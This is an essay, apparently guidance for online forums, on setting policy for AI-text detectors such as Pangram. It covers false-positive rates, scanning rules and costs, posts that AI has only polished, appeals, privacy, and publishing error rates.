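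A forum can also decide how much harm it will accept and work out the false positive rate it needs. To limit wrongful removals to one a week, it needs a rate of about 0.01%, and confirming that rate takes a test with no false positives on roughly 30,000 old posts. To limit wrongful suspensions to one a year, the test would need about 1.5 million. Hardly any forum has that many suitable posts, so in practice a forum can't show that automatic suspension is safe, however good the detector is. Suspension should therefore depend on evidence that a person has checked.

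### Which text to scan, and what it costs

The rules should set a minimum length below which a score doesn't count. In July, the newsletter site Substack announced a feature that lets readers run Pangram on posts and comments of more than 100 words (Centers, 2026, *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?*). That is a sensible starting minimum for a forum, and the archive test should use the same one. Ruby's passages also had at least 100 words, so the clean result doesn't cover one-line replies.

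The rules should also say what counts as one text. A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI after Pangram labelled a section of an old essay "100% AI" with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) denies using AI and reports that Pangram labelled the whole essay "100% human", also with high confidence. The section was about 300 words long and the essay about 5,000. Cutting the section into smaller pieces also changed the verdict to human.

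Anyone who can choose which part of a post to scan can try several parts until one is flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 0.15% of passages and someone scans ten passages from a long post, the chance of at least one false flag can reach 1.5%. A simple rule is to scan each post once, as the member submitted it, leaving out quotations and code. The archive test then has to treat old posts the same way.

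Scanning every post with Pangram 4.1 would cost this forum about $400 a week, or $21,000 a year, at about $40 per 1,000 short posts. Jabarian and Imas compare detectors by the price of a scan divided by recall, which came to about two cents per AI passage caught for Pangram in 2025. That figure leaves out the cost of scanning human posts. Including that cost, a week of scanning on this forum would catch about 243 AI posts at roughly $1.65 each. Scanning only newcomers' first posts and posts that members report would cost far less. The archive test would cost about $80 at the same price per post.

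### Posts that AI has only polished

Many communities want to allow help with grammar but ban text that a chatbot wrote. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews under that kind of rule. The detectors misclassified a substantial share of the reviews that an LLM had only polished as AI-generated, so they couldn't reliably tell permitted use from forbidden use.

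Raising a detector's threshold may do little to spare edited text. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of AI-refined abstracts it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. This casts doubt on Jabarian and Imas's suggestion that a strict cap would help because a detector with a high threshold would be unlikely to flag light editing. However, Karr and colleagues' prompt allowed more than grammar fixes, so their result may overstate the problem for light edits.

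A community that lets people polish their writing with a chatbot shouldn't punish anyone because of a detector score alone. It can ask the author what the chatbot did and accept an earlier draft as evidence. It could instead ban all AI wording, which would make flags easier to interpret but take away a tool that people writing in a second language may depend on.

A community needs to include examples in whichever rule it picks. After LessWrong announced its policy, members asked about posts that they dictate and then have a model clean up. A moderator replied that this was a completely different use that hadn't come to mind when the policy was written, and that it was fine if the editing was light.

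### Notice and appeals

A community should tell an author what happened to the post, which rule it broke, whether a detector played a part, and how to appeal. Even large platforms rarely explain how to appeal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two, Reddit and X, that mentioned appeals when discussing the moderation of AI content, and neither said how it handles them.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give affected users the reasons for a moderation decision and disclose any automated decision-making, as a guide to *Article 17* explains. Online platforms must also have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and can't make those decisions solely by automated means, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules, but a volunteer forum could follow the same principle by giving each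 appeal to a moderator who wasn't involved in the first decision.

The moderator who hears an appeal shouldn't just run the detector again, since the same text will probably get the same score. Any suspension should wait until the appeal is over, and a member shouldn't lose the appeal for having no drafts. Successful appeals are worth counting, but the count will understate the errors because some newcomers will leave without appealing.

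### Sending members' posts to an outside company

Most good detectors run on their developers' computers, so a community that uses one usually has to send its members' writing to the developer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) accepts that detecting illegal content can involve processing personal data. Detecting AI text that breaks only a forum's own rules is unlikely to be a stronger reason for processing that data. Karr and colleagues tell universities to check privacy law before uploading students' confidential work.

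A forum should send the vendor only public posts. It can limit the risk further by removing usernames and telling members which company receives the posts. The moderators should also find out whether the vendor keeps the text or trains on it. If it does, the archive posts from this year's test could be in next year's training data, and the detector would look more accurate than it is when tested on them again. The moderators can avoid this by saving half of the archive sample for the later test.

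### Publishing the error rates

Several researchers want organisations to publish how often their detectors are wrong. Jabarian and Imas recommend making public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, part of what platforms must do to comply with the rules. LeeYouk's system for labelling images shows viewers the detector's measured accuracy and error rates, the test conditions, and the kinds of image on which it is known to fail. This idea came partly from interviews with six people, some of whom asked for evidence that a detector was credible. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* proposes measuring people too, by having platforms track how well a community's confidence matches its accuracy.

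None of these proposals has been tested much, but a forum could adopt a small version now. It could publish the size of its archive test, the number of flags, the detector's version and its recall on text from the latest models, and the number of successful appeals. It could also test its moderators by adding old posts to the review queue with the dates hidden and counting how many they label as AI.
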